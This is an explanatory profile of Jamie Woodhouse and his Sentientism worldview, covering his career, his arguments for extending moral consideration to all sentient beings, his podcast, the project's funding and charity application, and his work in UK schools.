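# Jamie Woodhouse: from management consulting to founding Sentientism

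## What did Jamie Woodhouse do before Sentientism, and how did his views form?

Jamie Woodhouse is a British former management consultant who founded the Sentientism project, which consists of a website, online communities, a podcast and a YouTube channel. He uses it to promote a worldview, or set of basic answers to what is real and who matters, that he sums up as "evidence, reason and compassion for all sentient beings". The word "sentientism" dates back to the 1970s, before his project began.

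Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as suffering or enjoyment. Woodhouse (2026), writing for teachers of religious education, gives pain, happiness, love and boredom as examples. He has shifted a little on whether an experience has to feel good or bad to count, though this makes very little difference for pigs or hens, which can suffer. Around October 2018 he posted *Humanism needs an upgrade... Sentientism?* on the forum of the Center for Inquiry, an American secularist organisation, to announce an article on the subject. When a reader there asked about Data, the emotionless android in *Star Trek*, Woodhouse replied that suffering and flourishing matter more than neutral experience, but that he would still give neutral experience some moral worth. Later, in Humanism Now's *Jamie Woodhouse on Sentientism plus Humanist Approaches to Asylum Policy*, he defined sentience as the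 capacity for good or bad experiences, while noting that some people use the word more broadly.

Giving a being moral consideration means counting its interests when deciding how to treat it, though not necessarily as much as everyone else's. Secular humanism is a non-religious outlook that bases ethics on reason and concern for human beings. Naturalism, as Woodhouse uses the word, means forming provisional beliefs from evidence and reason, without appeal to revelation or the supernatural. Woodhouse agrees with secular humanists about naturalism but disagrees with them about which beings should receive moral consideration.

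### Consulting, and what came after

Woodhouse, born in 1971, studied business at Aston University in Birmingham, according to Emma Park, who interviewed him in 2023 for the *Freethinker*, a British secularist magazine. He told her that he then had a corporate career, "mostly as a consultant". According to a biography of him from the animal-advocacy podcast Our Hen House, he left management consulting in 2017 after 23 years, so he would have started in about 1994, in his early twenties.

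Other biographies are vaguer. The one published with Clearer Thinking's *Evidence, reason, and compassion for all sentient beings (with Jamie Woodhouse)* (2022) mentions "a quarter century in the corporate world", and the host of Humanism Now said he had worked as a consultant and adviser for more than 20 years. These figures are compatible, since a quarter century may be 23 years rounded up, or it may include a corporate job outside consulting, which his "mostly" would allow for. None of these accounts names an employer, a client or an industry, so it is hard to say how senior he was or what he advised people about. They also don't quote a former colleague who could confirm the outline.

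Our Hen House's biography also says he left to concentrate on Sentientism. But in 2023 he described to Park a portfolio of charitable, NGO and open-data projects, with some ad hoc consulting, in which Sentientism had "become more and more central". He had given Claudia Hirtenfelder a similar account in 2022, in *Sentientism with Jamie Woodhouse*, an episode of her podcast on animals and society. An undated biography at OpenGlobalRights calls him a consultant, campaigner, writer and student, and lists Sentientism last among his interests, after effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good), open data and politics. Clearer Thinking's biography adds coaching and volunteering. By mid-2021 he was also speaking in schools as a humanist, and he was a ski instructor and race coach.

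The phrase "full-time advocate" does not appear until the promotional listing for Brain Shaman's *Jamie Woodhouse* (2026). It is more likely that he left a corporate career in 2017 with no single plan, and that one of several projects gradually replaced the others.

### Losing one religion and outgrowing humanism

Woodhouse grew up in a broadly Anglican tradition, became an atheist in his teens and then turned to humanism, attracted, Park writes, by its emphasis on positive moral values. According to Hirtenfelder's notes, he had believed in Christianity by default, and it never had much effect on his family's life. He turned away from religion because of ethical problems with it, which the notes do not list. In another podcast interview, he gave a more evidence-based reason, saying that he had learned about other religions and concluded that people had probably made religion up.

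The two reasons are different in kind, because a religion's cruel teachings do not show that its god does not exist. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, told Woodhouse in 2022 that atheists often come to their view because of their parents or a bad experience rather than evidence. Woodhouse called this entirely fair. So he may well have become an atheist before he developed the careful theory of evidence that he now offers in support of his atheism.

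He became a vegetarian at about 25, around 1996. According to Hirtenfelder's notes, he had some insight into the exploitation of animals as a child, though it took decades to lead to anything, and he was influenced by a relative who was already vegetarian. He told Park in 2023 that he had gone vegan "about five or six years ago", which suggests 2017 or 2018, two decades after he gave up meat and close to when he left consulting. He does not connect going vegan with leaving consulting in either conversation.

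Accounts differ slightly on what turned him against the limits of humanism. He told Park that its focus on one species had always concerned him and that going vegan made him look at it again. In Hirtenfelder's account, his relative's vegetarianism showed him how human-centred humanism was. Both can be true if an old concern became pressing once he had changed how he lived. The description of Changed My Mind's *Should you make changing your mind your worldview?* says he moved "from Christianity to Sentientism", which omits his long period as a humanist, the period that explains most of what he believes now.

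All of this comes from Woodhouse's recollections, some of them of events more than thirty years earlier, and nobody else has confirmed it in print. His writing from about 2018 on is the nearest thing to a record made at the time. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as JamieWoodhouse, he called himself an amateur and described sentientism as "basically secular humanism extended" to all sentient beings. That supports the last step of this account. His teenage atheism and his vegetarianism in the 1990s are known only from his own word, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

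### From people to animals

His argument for caring about animals begins with why he cares about other people. He told Park that he cares because they can suffer and flourish, and want to live. Shared species membership does not seem to him to be the reason, and he made the same point about shared DNA in Seldon Crisis' *Beyond Asimov's Humanism with Jamie Woodhouse*.

Other animals can suffer and flourish too. Woodhouse infers this from their evolutionary history, their behavior, and their nervous systems, which process information much as ours do. If the capacity to suffer makes a person matter, it should make a cow matter too, unless there is another reason to exclude the cow. He finds none, so he calls the exclusion arbitrary.

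The reasoning is consistent, but it depends heavily on the first step. Someone who cares about people because they can return the favour, or simply because they are people, can reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves. Greenberg raised a version of this objection with Woodhouse, asking whether a man who says that only his family and friends matter is wrong. Woodhouse allowed that there is no perfect objective standard to hold the man to, but he distinguished putting some people first, which he accepts, from giving everyone else no weight at all. He imagined a red button on the man's desk that would kill everybody else on the planet. If outsiders really count for nothing, the man might as well flip a coin to decide whether to press it, and Woodhouse was prepared to call that wrong.

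Greenberg reached the same conclusion by a different argument. He said that drawing the moral circle around every being that can suffer is also arbitrary, in the sense that nothing in the universe forces anyone to draw it there. He preferred to start from what people already value. Most people think it is bad to torture a random pig for no reason, and he argued that if they follow that thought through, they will find they care about far more beings than they had supposed. Woodhouse agreed at once. This version of the argument does seem stronger, because it requires only that people be consistent, but it can't persuade someone who honestly doesn't mind about the pig. Woodhouse seems to know this, since when Park asked him where universal compassion comes from, he first answered that it "can just be a choice".

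The argument also does not make all animals equal. When Park asked whether killing a cow is as bad as killing a baby, Woodhouse replied that he would not say so, but that both are bad and needless. He thinks a longer life or a richer range of experience might justify giving one being more weight than another, but species alone cannot.

Woodhouse took twenty years to move from vegetarianism to veganism, and he sounds a little rueful about it, perhaps because the move needed no new principle. If an animal's suffering is a reason not to eat its flesh, it is also a reason to ask how farmers produce milk and eggs. When Park said that many people strongly prefer a diet that includes cheese, butter, eggs and meat, he answered that taste and custom cannot justify mutilating animals, artificially impregnating them or separating them from their families. She suggested a compromise in which everyone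 eats less of these things. He agreed that less is better, but said that any reason for cutting down is also a reason for cutting down further, until nothing remains. She also raised the old defence that farm animals would not exist if people did not breed them for food, and he replied that the same defence would permit farming toddlers.

Then he applied the test to humanism. It had already persuaded him that a stranger's nationality or race is no reason to ignore their suffering, and he asked why species should be different. In his interview for Humanism Now, he said that a belief in human supremacy runs through most religions and many non-religious worldviews, and is still pretty central to humanism. On his website, Sentientism, he writes that humanism "needs this upgrade". In their 2021 article for The Humanist, *A New Dimension for Humanism?*, he and Amy Halpern-Laff, who works for a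 campaign against factory farming, urged humanists to be "out front" in opposing the exploitation of animals.

Some humanists have moved closer to his view. The host of Humanism Now pointed out that the latest Amsterdam Declaration, the international statement of humanist principles, refers to sentience. But one reader of Woodhouse's 2018 forum post, who liked the article, thought it was too soon to upgrade humanism because humanists were already having trouble persuading religious people that they do not worship themselves. Woodhouse answered that he would happily change his tactics, but would give up the philosophy only if he heard a good counter-argument. That seems a fair reply, since the reader's worry was about tactics.

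### Evidence, and a voice heard in prayer

The other half of Woodhouse's outlook concerns belief, which he discussed at length with Greenberg on Clearer Thinking. Greenberg was not sure he liked the word "naturalism" and asked what it covered. Woodhouse defined it as using evidence and reason to form beliefs that are provisional and probabilistic. New evidence may overturn them, and a person should hold each one with a degree of confidence that never quite reaches certainty outside formal systems such as mathematics. He had told another interviewer in *The Philosophy of Sentientism* (2021) that this applies to his own beliefs too.

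Woodhouse dislikes the view that only a randomised controlled trial can support a claim. He accepts personal experience as evidence, partly because his own thinking about sentience relies on his experience of being conscious. He thought it would be churlish not to let other people rely on theirs.

Greenberg tested this with religious experience. He began with people who meet God on psychedelic drugs, but decided that example was too easy because the drug is obviously disturbing the brain. He then asked whether hearing the voice of God while praying is evidence that God exists. Woodhouse said it was, but that he would still put the probability very low. Greenberg asked whether that low figure came from the evidence or only from Woodhouse's prior.

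A prior is the confidence a person has in a claim before the new evidence arrives. The standard rule for updating it, Bayes' theorem, can be put in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Neither man used figures, but invented ones show why the objection matters. Suppose hearing a voice in prayer is five times as likely if God exists as if God does not. Someone who began at even odds ends at five to one in favour, or about 83 per cent. Someone who began at a thousand to one against ends at two hundred to one against, or about half of one per cent. Both applied the rule correctly to the same evidence, but they still disagree almost completely because they started from different odds.

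"Maybe," Woodhouse said, but he gave two reasons for keeping his position. The first was that his prior is low because he has so far met no credible evidence for God, so he doesn't consider it a prejudice. The second was that evolved human brains produce experiences like the voice anyway. The second reason is stronger because it bears on the likelihood ratio. If people would hear such voices whether or not there is a God, the ratio is close to one, and hearing one should barely change anyone's belief, whatever their prior. The first reason is weaker against Greenberg, since a believer can say just as sincerely that her prior comes from her own experience. Woodhouse did not put the probability at zero, but he said he gives very low odds to all of the almost infinite number of things a person could believe without good evidence.

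Greenberg raised a harder case, in which the voice is coherent and seems to know things the listener could not easily know. He thought such a person might reasonably believe in God, even if there is no God. Woodhouse accepted that the experience would be compelling to that person but still thought the person wrong, and said he would stay very sceptical of any belief whose evidence nobody else could access. That settles how Woodhouse should judge the report, but it is less clear that it settles what the listener should believe, since she has evidence he lacks.

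Woodhouse argued that a belief without decent evidence is arbitrary, so a chocolate teapot is as good a candidate as God for the creator of the universe. Greenberg did not think the two were equally probable, and later in the conversation Woodhouse conceded that God, being the broader idea, was probably more likely and that he had perhaps been a little harsh. He is content to hold no belief about how the universe began until somebody finds out.

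Woodhouse also calls leaving animals out of moral consideration "arbitrary", and he thinks the two kinds of mistake reinforce each other. He told Hirtenfelder that people who believe animal farming is humane have a false belief about what happens on farms, not a lack of compassion.

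## How did he found the Sentientism community and podcast?

Woodhouse adopted an existing word. The FAQ on his website, Sentientism, traces it to a 1975 paper by Joseph L. Lewis, the earliest formal use he has found. Lewis was attacking Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion. He argued that membership of Homo sapiens should count whether or not the being is sentient, which is close to the opposite of what Woodhouse believes. Lewis used the phrase "intelligent sentientism" for the possibility of extending his view to other intelligent life, such as genetically engineered humans or aliens, but he did not include animals.

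In 1977 the political theorist John Rodman used the word "sentientism" to criticize a group of philosophers, including Peter Singer and Richard Ryder, who opposed speciesism, the practice of giving a being less weight because of its species. Rodman complained that they had extended moral concern only to most animals and had left the rest of nature "in a state of thinghood", valuable only for what it does for sentient beings. The theologian Andrew Linzey also defined the word critically in 1980, as an arbitrary preference for beings that can feel.

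Woodhouse accepts that his view discriminates against things that cannot feel, and thinks this is justified. He told Park that he cares deeply about trees and rivers, but only because of their effect on sentient beings. He thinks about species the same way. He would be comfortable if the number of farmed animals fell towards zero, with the last of them living in sanctuaries. He said human extinction would be a shame because of the good lives lost, but humanity as a category has no value of its own. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to flatten an ancient forest even if no creature could ever feel the loss will still side with Rodman. Woodhouse can only answer that all value depends on experience, which is the claim in dispute.

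Ryder, a British psychologist, used the idea positively in a 1991 paper, offering it as a secular alternative to religious ethics. He later developed "painism", which gives suffering more weight, and proposed it as an alternative to both utilitarianism and theories of rights.

### What Woodhouse changed

Woodhouse proposes two changes to these earlier ideas. The first is to apply naturalism more widely: earlier writers mostly used evidence and reason to decide which beings are sentient and which ones matter, while he wants people to use them for every belief they hold, including beliefs about gods, medicine and politics. The second is to make the worldview neutral between ethical theories, and he calls the result a "platform". He wants it to have room for Singer, a utilitarian who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, but also for someone who thinks a hen has rights that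 no benefit to others can override, and for someone who asks what a kind person would do with the hen.

The first change separates Sentientism from sentiocentrism, the purely moral view that all sentient beings deserve consideration. A devout Jain who refuses to harm any animal because her scriptures teach ahimsa, the principle of doing no harm, is a sentiocentrist. Many people in animal ethics have used the two words interchangeably and would call her a sentientist too, but Woodhouse would not if her beliefs rest on revelation. This is slightly awkward for him, because he told Park that ahimsa is one of the ancient sources of sentientism. He does allow that some religious people form their beliefs from evidence, so whether he would call her a sentientist depends on how she came to believe.

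He is fairly modest about how much of this is new. In *All of JamieWoodhouse's Comments + Replies*, his comment history on the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes Sentientism as a "modern re-casting" of Singer and Ryder. That seems about right for the ethics, but widening the naturalism matters more because it turns a position on who counts morally into a full worldview that people could hold instead of Christianity or humanism. The drawback is that the word now has two meanings, and a philosopher who calls herself a sentientist may not be taking a position on God.

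### Objections to the definition

An obvious objection is that this excludes religious people who already care about every animal. Woodhouse replies in the FAQ that he welcomes broad compassion whatever its source, and points to the Animal Interfaith Alliance for examples. But he maintains that evidence is a firmer basis for ethics than faith or an authority that nobody may challenge. He adds that religious people are sentient and so deserve the same compassion as anyone else, which is true but does not answer the objection.

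The argument about grounding is better. If a person spares animals because an authority told her to, she may stop when the authority changes its mind. Woodhouse made a related point in an interview with Annika van den Born of the podcast Future Based. According to the account on Sentientism, they discussed how belief in a "higher power" tends to warp compassionate ethics. But his experience of humanists weakens the argument. They share his naturalism, yet he complains that most of them still eat animals. If evidence and reason have not persuaded them to stop, it is hard to see why a vegan Christian's compassion should be less reliable than theirs. In practice the definition denies her only the label, since his groups are open to everybody.

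Park also worried that Sentientism gives too little guidance when interests conflict, and asked about mosquitoes, poisonous snakes and lions. Woodhouse's baseline was that nobody should needlessly harm or kill a sentient being, and he said that killing an animal, like killing a human, needs a strong justification. He suggested moving wild animals elsewhere before building new housing. He thought experiments on animals might be justifiable in extremely rare cases, and said he would put a neighbour in a chokehold if that were the only way to stop him torturing his dog. These answers are sensible enough, but they depend almost entirely on what "needlessly" means, which Sentientism does not define.

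Park also asked Woodhouse whether he needed some general principles. He replied that people desperate for clear principles can become overconfident, and that humans, as apes who evolved on the savannah, will sometimes not know what is best. In the FAQ, Woodhouse likewise leaves readers to decide, using their own ethical theory, whether a Sentientist should save a chicken or a human from a burning building. Some Sentientists want equal consideration for all, arguing that a simpler animal's pain may be just as intense and that the animal cannot explain it to itself or take a painkiller. Others would give the human more weight.

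A commenter, Aidan, had put the point more bluntly on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post by Woodhouse now titled *Sentientism*. He agreed with basically all of its claims but thought it "hardly a comprehensive moral system", since it takes no position on whether consequences or duties come first, whether moral truths exist, or how much future people count. Woodhouse agreed, and said he wanted a simple baseline that many people could share. He added that many effective altruists would find it obvious, but billions of people did not live by it.

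That is a reasonable defence of a theory about who counts, but it fits less well with the firm practical conclusion he draws. When Park asked whether a Sentientist must be vegan, Woodhouse said "I would suggest so", and that those who disagree have made mistakes. He may be right that most ethical theories require veganism once animals count, but his conclusion then depends on those theories and on his own view of what people need, not on the neutral platform alone.

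### From a magazine article to online groups

The project began with an article in the online magazine *Areo*, "Humanism Needs an Upgrade: The Philosophy that Could Save the World". Woodhouse wrote in a forum post from about October 2018, signed Jamie, that the idea resonated strongly with him and that he was surprised by how little public discussion of it he found. By April 2019, an American secular humanist outlet had published an article with almost the same title.

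In Sentientism's *Is Humanism good enough?*, Woodhouse set out the objections he kept hearing from fellow humanists. Humanism already had national organisations and a rich history, many humanists already cared about animals, and "sentientism" was a clunky word that might split a progressive movement. He had some sympathy with these objections and wrote that they gave him pause over his "rather amateur project". He went ahead mainly because he thought the word "humanism" encouraged people to focus on one species and gave them an excuse for not acting on their concern for other species. He had also tried adding a paragraph to Wikipedia's article on humanism that criticised humanism's focus on humans, but an editor deleted it almost immediately.

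Even some supporters still worry that the word "Sentientism" is clunky. The Irish atheist campaigner Michael Nugent (2021) endorsed the philosophy in *Why I am a Sentientist* but thought it might be possible to change the name.

Nobody seems to have recorded when the website or the Facebook group opened. The website was running by May 2020, when All-Creatures, an animal advocacy site, reposted *Is Humanism good enough?* (2020) from it. The order of the earliest posts in Sentientism's *Resources* suggests roughly how Woodhouse began. In the oldest, he announced a community on Letter.wiki, a site for public exchanges of letters. Essays followed, including one comparing Sentientism with other worldviews and one on extending the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to all sentient beings. He recorded a conversation of nearly three hours with the film-maker Jay Shapiro, who signed up as a Sentientist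 towards the end.

Woodhouse then gave talks and tried more platforms, according to later posts on Sentientism. The Association of Black Humanists invited him to speak over Zoom. He promoted an online debate on whether Sentientism is the best universal worldview, opened a community on WT.Social, a news-focused social network, and built the FAQ from questions that members of the Facebook group suggested. He asked supporters to help him find celebrity Sentientists, saying that he disliked celebrity worship but that famous people help make an idea normal. He also emailed academics, lawyers, writers and actors, and cheerfully admitted he had "spammed" them.

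Humanists, who already accept half of what he asks people to believe, remained his main audience. In early 2021 he spoke to Dorset Humanists on "taking humanism to the next level". The blurb he shared on Telegram, under the name Sentientism, included his charge that most humanists needlessly consume animal products. He made the case again to Central London Humanists on 20 April 2023.

He wrote articles for a wider public. *From Human rights to sentient rights*, published by OpenGlobalRights, proposes ending animal farming by redirecting subsidies and supporting farming communities through the change, and argues that this would strengthen the case for human rights. He also lists Sentient Media, *Free Inquiry* and *The Humanist* among the outlets that have published him.

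### How far the groups have grown

Woodhouse usually measures growth by number of countries. In his forum comments he put the Facebook group at 43 countries, then 56. He gives about 80 on his Sentientism page about the groups and more than 90 in a later forum post, and in an undated Telegram message from Sentientism he announced 1,999 members from 100 countries. The figure of 80 is probably out of date. For all the groups together, Hirtenfelder (in September 2022) and the website both give over 100 countries.

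The number of countries is a poor measure of a community, because one person who never posts can add a country, while a thousand new members in Britain would not change the count. There are also only about 200 countries, so the number has to level off even if the groups keep growing. The membership figure is more useful. About 2,000 people in 100 countries is an average of 20 per country, which is respectable for an idea with little public profile, though it does not show how many members take part or even agree. Woodhouse describes them as mostly interested lay people, with some academics, activists and policy people. In a November 2022 email update on Sentientism, he joked that about 7.7 billion humans remained to be persuaded.

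### The podcast and YouTube channel

Woodhouse had been recording "Sentientist Conversations" for YouTube, and he wrote in his launch post on Sentientism that the podcast would start with the audio from those videos. A directory listing (Woodhouse, 2020) shows the podcast publishing since "11/12/2020", which could mean 12 November or 11 December. December seems slightly more likely because the launch post appears on the website several posts after an invitation to a talk on 19 November. The podcast was certainly running by 2 January 2021, when Nugent linked to it.

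In the podcast's trailer, Woodhouse promised conversations about two questions, "what's real?" and "what matters?". He has since added "who matters?" and "how to make a better world?". The time he spends on each varies widely. In the May 2026 episode with Eva Meijer, a philosopher and artist, "what's real?" took about 28 minutes, and they did not reach "who matters?" until 47 minutes in. In the episode with the writer Ray Nayler, "what's real?" took about nine minutes and "who matters?" about 32, according to the timings in the podcast's Apple listing. Woodhouse asks what's real as well as who matters because his definition of Sentientism covers both, and a guest who cares about animals has answered only the second.

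Early podcast guests included the author AJ Jacobs, the environmental campaigner Zion Lights and the philosopher Stijn Bruers, who said his enemy was "arbitrariness". Park also lists the philosopher AC Grayling and Ingrid Newkirk, president of the animal rights group PETA, and notes that the activist Peter Tatchell predicted in episode 76 that "humanism will evolve into sentientism". Later guests include a Nigerian plant-based food entrepreneur, the founder of Hip Hop is Green and several psychologists.

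The guests do not all agree with the host. Meijer came to discuss citizens' assemblies that would include plants as well as animals, a position closer to Rodman's than to Woodhouse's. In February 2026 the writer Mari Andrew discussed faith, myth and whether morality needs God. The philosopher John Sanbonmatsu argued in March that utilitarianism and gradual welfare reforms risk distracting people from the real problem. Still, most guests are animal advocates or researchers sympathetic to them, so the show covers disagreements within that group better than it covers the views of outsiders such as cattle farmers.

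Some episodes are recordings of Woodhouse as a guest on other people's shows. Episode 195 came from the philosopher Richard Brown's show *Consciousness Live!*, and two of the five episodes released from February to June 2026 also came from other podcasts.

The episode numbers show roughly how fast the podcast grew. Episode 55 dates from May 2021. Woodhouse, posting as Sentientism, was promoting episode 151 on Telegram around April 2023, which fits Park's count of over 150 that year. Episode 228 came out on 11 June 2025, according to the podcast listing (Woodhouse, in *Sentientism*). The latest episode in the directory entry (Woodhouse, in *Sentientism*) is 247, from 7 June 2026.

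| Date | Episode | Episodes a month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 55 | about 10 (since launch) |
| About April 2023 | 151 | about 4 |
| June 2025 | 228 | about 3 |
| June 2026 | 247 | about 1.6 |

The early release rate overstates how quickly Woodhouse was recording, because he already had a stock of videos to release as audio. But the later slowdown is real. Excluding the two cross-posts, he published only three new conversations between 9 February and 7 June 2026. By then he was also busy with teaching materials and a possible book, which may explain some of the slowdown. The episode numbering is slightly imprecise. *Sentientism* (Woodhouse, 2026) gives a total of 241 episodes as of 16 January 2026, and the 9 February episode was number 243. The Meijer interview is number 246 on the podcast but 245 on the website. An error of one or two episodes does not affect the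 trend, but none of these figures shows how many people listen.

### Artificial minds

From the start, Woodhouse has held that an artificial being would deserve moral consideration if it were sentient, just as a sentient alien would. In the 2018 forum discussion, he also suspected that any sufficiently advanced AI would need good and bad experiences to operate. He gave no argument for this, and it is doubtful, because a chess program can rank moves from good to bad and no one supposes that it feels pleasure when it wins.

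Several guests have worked on AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, known for his work on AI safety, appeared in an early episode titled "Humans might one day need to beg AIs for our sentient rights". Kat Woods, who has co-founded several charities and works on making advanced AI go well for all sentient beings, argued in episode 166 that an AI with human-level general abilities and the right values would end factory farming. In the next episode, the novelist and AI researcher Jared Moore discussed what kind of relationships people want with AI.

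It is hard to know whether a machine is sentient, and Woodhouse can say little about it because he keeps the platform neutral between theories of consciousness. In the FAQ he tells readers to follow the science, and he notes that many Sentientists give a being the benefit of the doubt where its sentience is unclear. The neutrality hardly matters for a pig, whose brain and behaviour are so like ours that most theories count it as sentient, but theories disagree about computer programs. A functionalist, who thinks a mind is a matter of what a system does, could accept that a program is sentient, while someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue could not. Both can be Sentientists, but they would treat the same machine in completely different ways.

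## How is the project organised and funded, and what is it doing now?

In 2023 Woodhouse told Park that a Sentientist movement existed but was "anarchic, informal, unorganised", with "no governance, no money, no membership". By March 2026 he had applied to set up a charity, and a few supporters were helping to pay the costs. There is still no membership.

### How a movement without members works

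Woodhouse calls Sentientism "just a worldview, not an organisation" in Sentientism's *Groups*, where he lists more than 20 online platforms for following it or taking part. It has no rules beyond its definition, and people who disagree with it are welcome. The most active platform is a private Facebook group, which hides its posts from outsiders but lets anyone join. He suggests the encrypted Signal group for people who might be at risk if they spoke openly about their views, a concern in countries where atheism is a crime. Some of the platforms are probably quiet, since even the Facebook group has only about 2,000 members.

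Volunteers run several of these groups. Philip M. Powell set up and runs the Discord server. A volunteer called Michael looks after the Facebook group for England and organises the London meetups, and another called Patrick hosts the London WhatsApp group. Sash Joliffe speaks in schools, as Woodhouse does, and once gave Woodhouse five minutes of his own slot at the festival Vegan Camp Out to introduce Sentientism.

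Woodhouse seems to do most of the rest himself, so work on one task can delay another. In an October update on Sentientism (2025), he wrote that he had ten new podcast episodes waiting and had been slower to publish because he was concentrating on his book.

Anyone who accepts the definition can add a tile to the public wall in Sentientism's *We are Sentientists*. Twenty of the first thirty tiles belong to podcast guests, including the psychologist Melanie Joy and Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. Most of the guests' tiles end with nearly the same words about a naturalistic worldview and a "sentiocentric moral scope" (a moral scope is the set of beings a person thinks deserve moral consideration), so Woodhouse probably wrote them. The other ten are mostly shorter. One reads only "Ethical vegan since 1969", so its author's view of evidence is unclear, and two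 contain only a name. The wall is better evidence of whom Woodhouse has interviewed than of how many people have adopted the worldview on their own.

He also lists people who have not declared themselves Sentientists. His Twitter list covers "confirmed and suspected" Sentientists, and the suspected ones are largely vegan humanists and atheists, some of them famous. People on that list can ask him to remove them. A "Suspected Sentientists" page on his website adds historical figures. The name is a joke, but under his definition people can be Sentientists without having heard the word. He says there are millions of such people but doesn't explain how he arrived at the number. It may well be right, but most of them would have no connection with his project.

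### Is it a cult?

In the FAQ on Sentientism, Woodhouse addresses whether it is a cult and answers, "Er… no. If anything, it's an anti-cult." He argues that cults enforce beliefs nobody may challenge, while Sentientists commit to revising theirs when the evidence changes. He adds that cults are autocratic and punish people for leaving, whereas with Sentientism there is "nothing to join or leave".

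The point about leaving is more convincing because anyone can check it. The groups admit people who disagree, and someone who loses interest can stop reading. Woodhouse doesn't claim much authority over other Sentientists either. When he shared an interview with himself on the Sentientism Telegram channel in 2024, he added that most Sentientists would disagree with at least some of his opinions.

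The point about beliefs is weaker, since plenty of dogmatic groups think of themselves as open-minded. In early 2026 Woodhouse went further, arguing on Sentientism's Telegram that a worldview becomes dogmatic "by definition" as soon as it includes specific beliefs. But Sentientism includes the belief that every sentient being deserves moral consideration, and it is hard to see what experiment could refute it. His earlier willingness to drop the philosophy if he heard a good counter-argument is a better defence.

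### Money

In October 2025 and March 2026, Woodhouse thanked the same five supporters for helping to cover the project's costs through Patreon, Ko-fi and YouTube membership. One of them was the YouTube channel's first paying member. People can also buy mugs, T-shirts and stickers on Redbubble, or order his guests' books through a Bookshop.org page. In Sentientism's *Lunch (or just a drink) in London on 15th March*, he wrote that the project gets "a quid or two" from book purchases.

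He does not appear to have published accounts showing what the project raises or spends. The sums are probably tiny. If each of the five gave £5 a month, which is only a guess, they would provide £300 a year. That might cover web hosting and some software, but it is far less than a wage. He may have other donors whom he doesn't name, but he wanted a charity partly because it might bring "some funding and staffing", which suggests that he had little of either.

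### The application to become a charity

By October 2025 Woodhouse had drafted a constitution to submit to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, and was taking advice on possible trustees. He wanted "a little more structure and governance". In early March 2026 he said that he had submitted the application and that the Commission already had questions.

He did not say what the questions were. Regulators often question applicants, so this was not a sign that the application was in trouble. He does not seem to have announced a decision since, and it is unclear whether the charity now exists.

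One possible difficulty is that a charity in England and Wales can campaign but cannot exist for a political purpose, such as changing the law. If it exists to educate, it must also let people make up their own minds. Woodhouse wants governments to redirect farming subsidies so that animal farming ends. He also told Park that his aim was "to persuade eight billion humans to agree with me", and said that this was, in a way, not even a joke. He would have to describe the charity's purposes more narrowly, perhaps as teaching people about a worldview or protecting animals from cruelty.

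A charity would end "no governance", because its trustees would share legal responsibility for the money and the work. Sentientism itself would not have to become an organisation. People could be sentientists without joining the charity, just as many people are humanists without belonging to Humanists UK, the charity that promotes humanism. It is less clear who would settle arguments about the definition. Woodhouse currently writes it on his own website, and philosophers who dislike his version still use the word in their own way. Trustees might find it harder to be relaxed about such differences, because they would have to decide which work to fund.

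### Schools and teachers

Woodhouse calls working in schools the most fun part of his work for Sentientism. Although he thinks people made religion up, he mostly works through religious education. This is practical because its teachers already ask pupils what is real and how people should live, and many of them cover non-religious worldviews such as humanism. Local committees called SACREs set the curriculum for schools in their areas, so he has had to approach them one by one.

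Woodhouse reported on Telegram in early 2024 that Sentientism was not yet on any UK curriculum. He had received interested replies from committees in places such as Hull, Bristol and Coventry, and the organisations RE Today and VINE had developed teaching materials that included it. He had also run workshops in two schools.

By the summer of 2025 he had worked with "hundreds of different teachers", according to an update on Sentientism. He had run sessions for teachers' networks in areas including Gateshead, Wiltshire and South Wales, and had spoken at a Church of England conference for religious education teachers, where he was pleased with the feedback. He had also briefed the school speakers of Humanists UK. His school work at the time included:

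- an assembly for 10-year-olds, with a puppy called Luna
- a session about death for 12-year-olds
- a session for 14- to 16-year-olds on how Sentientists think about euthanasia
- two workshops on non-human ethics for 17-year-olds.

Two of these topics have little to do with farming or veganism, so he does seem to be presenting Sentientism as a whole worldview.

He then moved further into teacher training. In October 2025 he was preparing a workshop for trainee religious education teachers at University College London. By March 2026 he was also thanking contacts at Worcester University, the Harris Federation (a chain of schools) and AREIAC (the professional association for religious education inspectors, advisers and consultants). More schools were asking for speakers, and he was slowly building a network of volunteers to visit them.

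Training teachers will probably have more effect than visiting schools, because a teacher who likes the material can use it with a new class every year. Some have started using it. When Woodhouse advertised his second free webinar for teachers, he mentioned that teachers at the first had described their experience of teaching Sentientism. But he gives no total for schools or pupils, and he reported no curriculum adopting it in his updates of summer 2025, October 2025 and March 2026.

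Michael chose education as the subject of the London meetup in Sentientism's *Sentientist Afternoon* (2025) because the government might soon add religious education to the national curriculum. A national curriculum that mentioned Sentientism would reach far more pupils than Woodhouse could by persuading one committee at a time. But a project this small has a better chance of being heard by a local committee, such as Hull's, than by the national government.

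Parents might reasonably worry about a campaigner teaching their children. Woodhouse is open about wanting to make Sentientism normal, and a 10-year-old would struggle to argue with him. How serious the worry is depends largely on whether pupils also hear from people who disagree. London Vegans, which invited him to give an online talk, described his workshops as being about "Sentientism and other worldviews". That is somewhat reassuring, although the description may have come from him.

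### Meeting in London

Michael organised Sentientism's first in-person meetup, a picnic in Regent's Park, on 27 July 2025. The second, in October, was a journal club in a bar in the City of London, and the reading in Sentientism's *Sentientist Journal Club* included an article on insect farming. Others followed on 7 December and 25 January.

The event pages list 13 people for the December meetup. Sentientism's *Sentientist Afternoon* pages list 15 for the discussion of economics on 15 March 2026 and 8 for the one on culture and language on 17 May, when the Hackney half marathon was on and the pub was not taking table bookings. These counts may include people who signed up but did not attend. They are small for a city the size of London, but the group has met about every two months for most of a year, which is more than many informal groups manage.

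### A workshop on the worldviews of AIs

Woodhouse also ran a workshop at the 2025 conference AI, Animals and Digital Minds in London. He argued that both humans and AIs need worldviews with sound ways of forming beliefs and good moral scopes if things are to go well for "sentientkind". He suggested that Sentientism might be such a worldview.

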